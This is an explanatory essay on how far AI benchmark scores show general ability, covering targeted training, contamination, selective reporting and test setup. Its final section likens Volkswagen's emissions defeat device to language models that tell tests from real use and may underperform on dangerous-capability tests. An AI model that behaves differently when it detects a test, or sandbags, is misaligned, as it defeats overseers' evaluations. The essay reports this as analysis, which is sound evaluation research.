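GDPx, another test of professional work, gives the contingent explanation some support. It covers 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. If one ability decided all the results, the leading model should not have a clear weakness in one field. Chance could explain part of this weakness, since each field has fewer than 20 tasks on average, but GPT-6 Astra also trailed in software engineering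 on Epoch AI's index.

The index is much more reliable for comparing models whose scores are far apart. Most of the correlation behind it comes from including a wide range of models, many released years apart. A model 20 points ahead will probably also do better on work that no benchmark covers. Two models at the top span almost none of that range, so what each developer chose to train for can easily determine which one does a particular job better.

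## A statistical model of how design changes the evidence

A simple statistical model shows how much developers' choices of what to train for can distort a comparison between systems, and why targeted effort sometimes makes a score better evidence. It treats a score as a sum:

X = G + T + e

A system's score on a test is X = G + T + e. G is its general ability, meaning its performance over a stated range of tasks, converted to the test's scale. T is the number of points that targeted effort adds to the score without improving G, and e is noise, such as the luck of which items were on the test. A system with G = 60, T = 12 and e = −2 scores 70, and so does a system with G = 70, T = 0 and e = 0. An evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell the two systems apart.

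### Covariance and correlation

The evaluator can still ask whether higher-scoring systems tend to have more general ability. The covariance of G and X measures this. It is each system's deviation from the average G multiplied by its deviation from the average X, averaged over all the systems in some population. It is positive if G and X tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

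Because X is a sum, its covariance with G splits into parts:

cov(G, X) = cov(G, G) + cov(G, T) + cov(G, e)

The covariance of G with itself is its variance, var(G). If the noise really is luck, it has nothing to do with ability, so cov(G, e) is zero. That leaves

cov(G, X) = var(G) + cov(G, T)

The term var(G) measures how much the systems differ in general ability. A larger var(G) helps the evaluator because a test can only detect differences that exist. The other term, cov(G, T), is positive if designers put more targeted effort into the better systems and negative if they put more into the worse ones.

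A correlation puts this on a scale from −1 to 1 by dividing it by the standard deviations of G and X. If the noise is also unrelated to T, then

var(X) = var(G) + var(T) + var(e) + 2cov(G, T)

corr(G, X) = [var(G) + cov(G, T)] ÷ √(var(G) × var(X))

If every developer adds the same number of points by targeting, var(T) is zero and the correlation doesn't change. The problem arises when some developers target much more than others.

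### Four cases

Suppose that var(G) = 1 and var(e) = 0.25, so that the noise has half the standard deviation of general ability.

| Targeted effort | var(T) | cov(G, T) | cov(G, X) | var(X) | Correlation of G with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated to ability | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.67 |
| Mostly on better systems | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.05 | 0.94 |
| Mostly on worse systems | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | −0.33 |

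Effort unrelated to ability leaves the covariance at 1 but increases the variance of the scores. The score accounts for 80% of the variance in G without targeting (the square of the correlation, 0.89) and only 44% with it.

When better systems get most of the effort, the correlation can rise above 0.89, because targeting exaggerates real differences between systems and makes the noise small by comparison. This requires a very close link between G and T. With var(T) = 1, targeting improves the correlation only if cov(G, T) is above about 0.72.

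The exaggeration also means that each extra point of score should raise the estimate of G by less. The best straight-line estimate rises by cov(G, X) ÷ var(X) per point, which is 0.80 with no targeting and 0.47 when effort goes mostly to better systems. A 10-point lead on the test therefore suggests a lead of 8 points in general ability without targeting, but less than 5 with it. With this targeting, a buyer can trust the ranking more but should trust the size of the lead less.

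### The condition for reversal

A higher score becomes evidence of lower general ability when cov(G, X) is negative, which happens when

cov(G, T) < −var(G)

For scores on a continuous scale, this is the counterpart of a likelihood ratio below 1. Dividing both sides by var(G) shows that the condition holds when developers add, on average, *more than one point* by targeting for every point of general ability their system lacks. In the last row of the table they add 1.5 points, so a system 10 points below average in general ability gets 15 extra points and scores 5 above average. If they added exactly one point, the score would be no guide to general ability.

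That condition is demanding because it also requires targeted effort to vary more from system to system than general ability does. This follows because a covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. A weaker negative relation only makes the evidence less informative. For example, with var(T) = 1 and a covariance of −0.5, the correlation is still 0.45.

### Higher stakes and the ability to game a test

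Economists have studied the same problem in people who know they are being judged. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in two hidden ways: their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can improve on it. An observer sees only the final action. As the stakes rise, or the action becomes easier to manipulate, the observer learns more from it about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

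A follow-up by Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, gives a formula very close to the one above:

x = η + mβγ

The natural action η corresponds to G, and mβγ corresponds to T, where γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the action is to manipulate, and β is how much weight the decision-maker puts on it. If gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, this is the case in which targeting lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.67. The formula also shows why var(T) can grow. If buyers put twice as much weight on a benchmark, every developer's T doubles and var(T) quadruples, which in the example would lower the correlation from 0.67 to 0.44.

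This formula has no noise, so the action is a perfect guide when the decision-maker ignores it, and any gaming makes it imperfect. This is consistent with the 0.94 in the table, because targeting can raise the correlation only when there is noise for it to outweigh.

The follow-up recommends that a decision-maker commit to relying on the data less than seems best. In one example, a decision-maker who keeps updating the weight on x to fit people's latest behaviour settles at about 0.68. A fixed weight of 0.59 would make decisions more accurate because people would game x less. A government that buys a lot of AI might use benchmarks this way. A small firm couldn't, because developers wouldn't notice, so it would only make worse use of its evidence.

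Gaming ability can include skill at manipulation, how much a person gains from a better result, and willingness to cheat, as Frankel and Kartik list in their slides *Improving Information*. Its covariance with quality can be positive, for example if well-prepared students also have better access to test coaching, or negative, if sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on their products.

Developers can also raise a score by changing the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models a firm that puts effort into influencing a benchmark's design so that items it does well on get more weight. The return on this effort grows with the stakes attached to the score. The points gained this way also belong in T, even if the firm does not change the system's training.

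### Why better systems might get more targeted effort

Spence's theory of costly signals, set out in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), explains how effort that adds nothing to a person's ability can still reveal it. In his model, an employer can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, regardless of their education. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2.

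Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer guesses correctly about each applicant. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

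The example depends on what Spence calls a critical assumption, that signalling costs are lower for more capable people. If the costs were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. For AI, the assumption would hold if a more able system needed less practice to gain a given number of points on a test. Targeting would then take its developers less effort, which would make cov(G, T) positive. The assumption would fail if developers could gain the same points with as little effort by having a weak system memorise the answers. Spence also notes that signalling costs can fall with one kind of ability and not with another, so a score might be a good signal of programming ability but a poor one of legal reasoning.

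Reyes, Riehl and Xu found something similar in Brazil in *Stakes and Signals* (2024). Many students took a national exam, the ENEM, that measured the quality of their schools. Between 2009 and 2017, federal universities began using it for admissions, at different times in different states. This let the researchers compare students for whom the exam mattered a little with similar students for whom it mattered a lot.

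When the stakes rose, the gap in average scores between private and public school students grew by about 10%, and test preparation seems to have been part of the reason. But the scores also became better predictors of who would stay in college and graduate, with correlations rising by roughly 10% to 30%. Private school students had improved on a wide range of skills, especially ones that predicted success in college.

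This is good evidence that targeted effort can make a score more informative, but it is weaker evidence about AI. A system's training data may contain the test items, whereas students can't normally practise on the exam questions. Some of the preparation may also have made students better at college work, in which case it should count as G in the formula.

### Why worse systems might get more

Work on a test can also leave developers less time to improve what the test doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who pays somebody to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' scores on tests that cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. If the two kinds of teaching compete for a teacher's time, paying for scores draws effort away from the unmeasured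 kind. The case for paying for scores is stronger when teaching one kind makes the other easier.

The best contract sometimes contains no incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail isn't. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and effort on one takes the place of effort on the other, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for finishing on time.

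A similar trade-off can produce a reversal among AI developers. Suppose each developer has a budget b, in units that each add one point of general ability, and moves an amount h from general work to targeting. Each unit of targeting adds 1.5 points to the score. Then G = b − h and T = 1.5h, which gives, leaving out noise,

X = b + 0.5h

If all budgets are equal, the developers who move the most effort to the test get the highest scores and the worst systems. If budgets differ, richer developers tend to have both better systems and higher scores, which raises the correlation between score and quality. When b and h are unrelated, the correlation reverses only if var(b) < 0.5 × var(h), meaning that the variance in budgets is less than half the variance in diverted effort. Reversal therefore seems unlikely across the whole market, where budgets vary widely, and more plausible among a few companies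 of similar size.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI benchmarks. A benchmark's designer chooses how much each item counts, and a laboratory then divides its effort between pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The theory accounts for whether work on one item also improves others, which determines how much of that work would count as T. The researchers also used a family of small language models to estimate the cheapest way to improve performance on each item in several well-known tests. Fine-tuning on examples was cheapest for about half the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. A laboratory that wanted a higher average at the lowest cost would therefore put much of its money into fine-tuning. That might leave the model's general ability much the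 same, although the study doesn't measure this.

Some evidence suggests that developers put more work into their weak areas. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used data from LM Arena, where people choose between two systems' answers. Developers improved more in categories where they were behind their competitors, though they kept some of their particular strengths. If they caught up by targeting, cov(G, T) would be negative. But they may have caught up through real improvement, and the leaderboard scores alone can't separate the two.

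### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that targeting adds the same number of points whatever the system's ability. Real scores stop at 100%, so a system that would score 95% without targeting can gain at most 5 points, while one that would score 60% can gain up to 40. Suppose every developer closes 80% of the gap between its system's ability and a perfect score. A weaker system then gains 0.8 points more for each point by which it trails a stronger one, so before noise the scores keep the right order but span only a fifth of their original range. If the noise stays the same, the correlation between score and ability drops from 0.89 to 0.37.

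Separating G from T also takes judgement, because whether a gain counts as G or T depends on the range of tasks the evaluator has in mind. For example, practice on coding problems may improve a system's coding in general but not its legal work. Noise can also become targeting if a developer tests many versions and submits the one that scored highest by chance.

Every term in the formula, like the general factor, depends on which systems are in the population. Raman and colleagues find that a growing number of leading systems perform at about the same level. Suppose the leading systems have a quarter of the variance in general ability that all systems have, while targeted effort varies just as much and is unrelated to ability. The correlation then falls from 0.67 to 0.41. Reversal also becomes easier, because the covariance has to be below −0.25 instead of −1.

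### What disclosure would restore

Outsiders usually can't see T. If a developer disclosed it, an evaluator could subtract it from the score, leaving G + e, which has a correlation of 0.89 with general ability in all four cases. Even a rough figure would help. Subtracting one whose random error has half the standard deviation of general ability gives a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the raw score when targeting is unrelated to ability.

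An evaluator can do better still by treating T as evidence. When effort goes mostly to better systems, heavy targeting is a sign of a good system, and subtracting T discards that information. Using X and T together gives a correlation of 0.94 in that case, about the same as without disclosure. When effort goes mostly to worse systems, using both raises the correlation from −0.33 to 0.92. Full disclosure always removes the reversal, because systems with the same T can differ in score only through general ability and noise.

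T is hard to estimate from developers' records because it is measured in points, while the records cover money, staff time and training tasks. A developer could estimate T by training a system with and without the targeted material. If the material added 12 points on the test and 2 points across the wider range of tasks, T would be about 10. Few outsiders could repeat the experiment, and the developer would have a reason to report a low figure.

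Evaluators can also try to make T equal for every system. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) discusses train-before-test, a method that gives every system practice on the test's kind of task before comparing them. If this works, var(T) falls towards zero and the correlation returns towards 0.89. But on reasoning tasks, the same system can do much better or worse depending on which training set the evaluators use, and in specialised fields such as medicine they would have to pay experts to write one. The paper therefore proposes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training set.

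An outsider can compare tests that developers probably targeted with tests they probably didn't, without the developers' help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if a leading laboratory had ever publicly reported a score on it, and estimated systems' abilities separately from each group of benchmarks. The comparison gave no statistically significant evidence of targeting or selective reporting. This is mildly reassuring, but the division is crude, because a laboratory may report a score on a test it never prepared for, and preparing for one test may raise scores on similar tests in the other group.

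### One system taken alone

You can't tell from a correlation across many systems how much of a particular system's score comes from targeting. Suppose a system scores 2 points above average, on a scale where general ability has a standard deviation of 1. The best straight-line estimate of its general ability is 1.6 points above average if nobody targets the test, and about 0.9 above if targeting is unrelated to ability or goes mostly to better systems. If targeting goes mostly to worse systems, the estimate is 0.4 below average. Choosing among these estimates requires information beyond the score.

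Even an evaluator who knows which case applies can only estimate ability within a wide range. When targeting is unrelated to ability, the estimate of 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.75. The system could easily be average, with a score raised by a lot of targeting, or nearly as good as its score suggests.

The correlation also doesn't show what would happen if a developer did more targeting on that system. When effort goes mostly to better systems, an evaluator who sees an extra point of score should usually raise the estimate of general ability by about half a point. But if the developer gained that point by increasing T, the system's general ability hasn't changed and the higher estimate is wrong. A developer who knows that evaluators reason this way has a motive to increase T.

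## When systems are fitted to their tests

A developer who trains a system with a particular test in mind is much like a scientist who builds a theory to fit existing results. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such results support the theory less than results the scientist didn't use. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory *accommodates* the results used to build it and *predicts* the others. Most AI systems probably do some of both on any well-known test, and the score alone doesn't show how much of each.

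### Prediction and accommodation

The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people who each name the outcomes of 100 coin flips. Alex watches the first 99 flips, recites them, and adds that the last one will be heads. Petra writes down all 100 in advance, also ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Their lists are identical, but most of us would trust only Petra's prediction of the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is less than 1 in 10²⁹, so Petra very probably has a method that works. Alex had already seen those flips and needed no method to list them.

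Marc Lange changed the example so that the first 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. In this version, Alex seems about as trustworthy as Petra, because anybody can see the pattern and continue it. Seeing the data first therefore matters only when the data could be a list of unconnected facts, which someone can repeat without learning anything about the next fact. The same doubt applies to a test that a model saw in training, since the model may have learned a method from the items or only the answers.

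Some philosophers have gone further and argued that results give no support to a theory built to fit them. Ronald Giere reasoned that such results had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn that holds black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose we draw 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black. We conclude that about 62% of the urn's tickets are black. Although we based that conclusion entirely on the draws, they support it very well, because a different proportion in the urn would probably have produced a different figure.

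John Worrall's rule against double use is more limited. He treats a theory as a core claim plus some free parameters, numbers that the claim leaves open. The claim that light is a wave, for example, leaves open the wavelength of each colour. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the bright and dark bands, and work out the wavelength. If light is a wave, the bands support the claim that sodium light has that wavelength. They don't support the core claim that light is a wave, because a different spacing would only have led physicists to infer a different wavelength. Support for the core claim has to come from a result that follows without adjusting a parameter to fit it, such as the bright spot that the wave theory implies at the centre of a disc's shadow.

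For a benchmark, the core claim might be that a model is good at programming, and the free parameters would include its prompt, step limit and even weights. A developer who adjusts these until the score is high has good evidence about which settings suit the test, but on Worrall's rule still needs other evidence for the core claim.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the advantage of prediction by overfitting. Real data contain random error, so a theory that matches them too closely has matched some of the error as well, and it will do worse on new data. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we can inspect both theories, we can estimate how well each will predict:

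estimated accuracy = log Pr(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so the formula rewards a close fit and penalises flexibility. Once we have both estimates, it no longer matters who saw which data. But if we can't inspect the theories, Penny's successful predictions are a reason to think she hasn't overfitted.

Evaluators of language models are usually in this last position. Even if they could see the weights, the formula wouldn't help them much, because it would heavily penalize any network with billions of weights, and some such networks predict new text very well. So knowing what a developer did with the test items is more useful for judging an AI system than it would be for judging a simple theory in physics.

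### Climate models and past temperatures

Climate modellers regularly face this problem. Aerosols, small particles that come partly from industry, have an overall cooling effect, but its strength is very uncertain. Modellers therefore try different strengths and keep those that make the model best match past temperatures. Many climate scientists hold that this match then can't count in the model's favour. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that it often can.

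They begin with two families of curves, straight lines (y = αt + β) and parabolas (y = αt² + β), where α and β can each be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The support for a family depends on how probable it makes the data, averaged over its 16 members:

Pr(E | L) = Σ Pr(E | Lαβ) × Pr(Lαβ | L)

E is the data, L is the family of straight lines, and the last term is how plausible each line was beforehand. Suppose the measurements at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 5 and 7, with a random error of standard deviation 1, and all members of each family are equally plausible beforehand. The line with α = 2 and β = 1 fits perfectly, so a scientist would choose those values. The same measurements also favour straight lines over parabolas by about 250 to 1, because none of the 16 parabolas comes close to all three points.

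Averaging also penalises flexibility. A family that can match any three numbers would include a perfect fit here too, but most of its other members would fit badly, so its average would be low.

Steele and Werndl find similar reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, which compared climate models that include both natural and human influences with models that include only human ones. Harvey and Kaufmann varied the aerosol effect and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and checked each version against about two and a half centuries of temperatures. The versions that fitted best all included both influences, and their aerosol effects lay in the weaker half of the range. So the same temperatures narrowed down the aerosol effect and gave a reason to prefer one group of models. In another comparison, two groups of models by Knutti and colleagues fitted past temperatures equally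 well with the same range of aerosol effects, so the temperatures gave no reason to prefer either group.

Data used to fit a model can also confirm it, to the extent that a worse model could not have been fitted to them equally well. Steele and Werndl add that the data must be relevant to the model's purpose. Past temperatures may not be relevant to predicting the future climate if that climate works differently. The same data also shouldn't be counted twice. A detective who suspects a guest because of an earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as further proof.

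In their later paper, *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science* (2022), they accept part of the intuition against double use. In cross-validation, a standard statistical method, a modeller repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and checks it against the rest. This keeps fitting and checking separate in each round, although all the data are eventually used for both.

The same condition separates harmless from serious fitting in AI. Suppose a developer tries ten prompts on a 500-item test, and the model gets 90% with the best of them. If the prompts differ only by luck, choosing the best one would add about 3 points to the score of a model with a true rate of 60%, so 90% is still strong evidence of a better model. If the developer instead trains the weights on the 500 items until the model gets them all right, the score is nearly worthless as evidence, because almost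 any large network could reach it.

### A fresh copy of a mathematics test

Developers may not be able to tell from their own training records whether a model has memorised a test. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that training error falls and test accuracy rises whether the model is learning the task or learning the answers. Distinguishing the two requires a different measurement, for example with variants of the test items that the developers never had, or with questions written after they collected the training data.

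*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. People wrote new problems in the same style without using language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems on which the answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 problems remained. The researchers named this set GSM1k and kept it private.

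If the new problems were harder, every model would do worse on them and the comparison would show nothing about memorisation. Three checks suggest that they weren't:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.
- Two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both.

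Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. With 1,205 problems, chance moves a score by only about 1 percentage point, so chance alone does not explain an 8% drop. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while leading models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. The models with large drops could still do much of the mathematics. Phi-2 did 6% worse but solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

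Contamination explains part of the drop. A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has seen before, so Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the GSM8K test items. Models that gave them higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Mixtral-8x22b and its instruction-tuned version gave the items the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models but had similar drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the items a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and information about GSM8K solutions may have leaked in through that model. Developers may also have collected training problems similar to GSM8K's, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

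All of these routes bias the inference upwards, but the size of the bias depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the leading models showed so little overfitting. Their developers may have kept the test out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have learned arithmetic well enough that contamination didn't matter. They lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to protect only its largest model. If they are right, a contaminated test can still give roughly the right score for a strong model, although an evaluator would need fresh problems to confirm it.

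GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, since the best models were already above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024. But its main finding about leading models fits a more recent judgement by Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. He said he was pretty sure that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, also do well on similar questions. This is an informed opinion, and results from a new test of the same kind and difficulty would be better evidence.

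Some developers check for copied items themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, including GSM8K's, to find identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. A careful check like this can rule out most copying, but a model trained on no test items can still have had far more practice than its rivals at the kind of task in the test.

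### Comparing models after equal preparation

A developer may add question-and-answer examples to pretraining, or choose the mixture of pretraining text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practices training on the test task and don't regard them as cheating. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark items, trains a small program to recognise the top-ranking documents, and keeps the best-scoring tenth of the text.

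To find out how much such practice matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Newer models tend to have more computation behind them, so the researchers fitted this equation to separate the two effects:

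A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used to pretrain it, c is the point at which the model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy over older models pretrained with the same amount of computation. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

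The researchers then gave every model the same further training, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers also gave the extra training to one copy of each older model and left another copy alone. The copies with extra training led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' original leads.

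The newer models' lead might still have come from memorised test questions, so the researchers also looked at ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual version of these tests, a program checks which of several answers a model gives the highest probability, and newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models moved well ahead. A model that had memorised the questions should have led in both versions. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice tests, a skill that helps on MMLU but has little use elsewhere.

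The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on six hundred thousand mathematics problems could teach an older model some mathematics, as well as getting it used to the test. If so, the newer models' lead may have been a real advantage, which the older models gained through the extra training. Equal preparation removes that advantage, so the method can also err in the opposite direction, hiding a real difference from a buyer who plans to use a model without further training.

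Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later extended the method to more tests in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026), tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks order each pair of models. Tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

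Equal preparation also strengthened the general factor, which accounted for 86% of the variance after tuning. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks may therefore come from uneven preparation, which is encouraging for predicting performance on one task from another. But the models were trained for each task before being tested, so the result doesn't show that a model would do well on an unfamiliar task without that training. The models also had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 probably have.

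*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* applies the idea to models tuned for mathematical reasoning. Each model is first trained on a single problem with a known answer. It then attempts the test problems repeatedly, and the training software rewards its most common answer to each, without using an answer key. In the original reports, tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight mathematics model had beaten the untuned one by an average of 27 points. After this preparation, the gap almost vanished.

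Practising on the test problems could itself cause overfitting, even without the answers. The researchers checked this by practising on one half of a test and scoring the other, and the results were nearly the same for both halves. One group of tuned models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. These models had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, which suggests that this training improved their reasoning. So a higher score from training for a test sometimes reflects greater ability, and equal preparation can help identify those cases. Outsiders can't run this procedure on systems whose weights are secret, including the leading commercial models.

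### The best of 27 versions

A developer can also raise a score without training on anything, by testing many versions and publishing the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LM Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes and then called Chatbot Arena, let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw any score they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

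Suppose that a company submits 27 equally good versions, and that each measured score differs from the true level by an independent random error. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one error is less than z standard errors above zero. The chance that all 27 are below z is then

Φ(z)²⁷

This equals one half when Φ(z) is about 0.975, so z is about 1.95. Half the time, then, the best version will score more than 1.95 standard errors above its true level. The average is slightly higher, about 2.0. The company would gain this much from luck alone, even if the 27 versions were copies of one model.

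Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model without telling the site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with an error range of about 20 points either way. Chance easily explains the 17-point difference, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. If those ranges are the usual 95% intervals, one standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal versions would gain about 22 points by chance.

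Versions normally differ in true quality as well. If true quality varies as much as the random error does, the best of 27 scores would be about 2.8 standard errors above the average version's true level, and half of that gap would reflect better quality. Choosing the top-scoring version is therefore a sensible way to build a better product, but its winning score overstates how good it is. A fresh set of votes on that version would correct the overstatement.

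Private testing also gives a company more of the site's questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Such training also makes general performance look better than it is, and fresh votes on the same site wouldn't correct this, because the model has become better at what the site's users reward. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard and which had complained about its treatment there. That is a reason to read their criticism of the site with some care, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that choosing the best of several scores inflates the result.

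### Choosing the setup and the questions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles in which a system has to work out the rules for itself. According to ARC Prize's results, which Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% on the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Fable therefore ranks first if both systems use the standard setup, but Astra ranks first by 21 points if its best result is compared with Fable's standard result.

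Whether the adapted setup biases the inference depends on the claim. The result is good evidence that Astra can solve these puzzles under some conditions, which is what a claim about capability requires. A standard setup might even understate that capability if it handles one company's models badly. In a small example of this, Zhang and colleagues found that the usual 256-token limit cut some models off before they finished reasoning on GSM1k, so they raised it to 1,000. But the 100% score overstates what a customer would get from Astra with ordinary software. It also doesn't show that Astra is better than Fable, because nobody adapted the setup for Fable in that comparison.

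Test-makers can also push scores down. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that people find easy, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models still answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try.

Building a test from easy questions that models got wrong makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. For example, a model might get 98% of easy questions right, with half its errors coming from a fixed weakness, such as misreading diagrams, and half from slips it would rarely repeat. If test-makers ask it only the questions it missed, it will score about 50%. Another model without that weakness might get almost all of them right. The bias is therefore largest for models that share the weaknesses of those whose errors supplied the questions. A low score shows that a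 weakness exists, but not how often it matters.

The scoring rule lowered the results further. The five best models averaged 86% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time, so part of the drop may come from occasional errors adding up. The 86% figure is therefore too low an estimate of how often the next answer will be right, but it may be a better guide for someone who needs a long series of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling and hide its floor, and testing for consistency on easy questions is a reasonable way to look for the floor.

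### When a good result points the other way

All of these upward biases make a high score weaker evidence of general ability. A higher score suggests a *worse* system only if targeting adds more than a point for each point of general ability the system lacks. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" for an extreme form of targeting, in which developers prioritize high scores even while their models lag in the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

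*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a case where a higher score on one test went with lower scores on others. It compared a small model that its makers had tuned for research on ageing with the model they started from. The tuned model got 63.1% on the main ageing test, and the original got 21.7%. But the tuned model got only 6.6% on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, against the original's 70.0%, and 22.0% on a broad test of knowledge, against 38.4%. Someone who used the ageing test to choose between them for general work would have picked the worse one. The software also handled the two models' output differently, so the tuning data may not explain the whole gap. And one pair of models doesn't show that high scores on ageing tests usually go with poor arithmetic.

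Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clearer case of a product built to do well only under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed and the position of its steering wheel. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers from West Virginia University had earlier found high emissions by testing some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

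More laboratory tests of the same kind would have kept giving the same good result. A pass could even be evidence that a car cheats. Suppose, with invented figures, that honest diesel cars pass 80% of the time because low emissions are hard to achieve, and cars with cheating software pass 99% of the time. If half of all models cheat, a pass raises the chance that a model cheats from 50% to about 55%, while a failure raises the chance that it is honest from 50% to about 95%. An honest car that narrowly fails may be much cleaner on the road than a cheating car that passes.

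Volkswagen's engineers built their switch deliberately, but a language model might acquire a similar one without anyone planning it, since its training data include descriptions of AI tests and its rewards depend on what a grader can see. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

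Recognising a test biases a model's score only if the model then behaves differently. A model that knows a mathematics problem comes from a benchmark still has to solve it, and a careful driver may drive the same way whether or not an examiner is in the car. On a test of whether a model follows safety rules, any bias is likely to raise the score, because the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. On a test of dangerous abilities, bias could lower the score if the model does less than it can.

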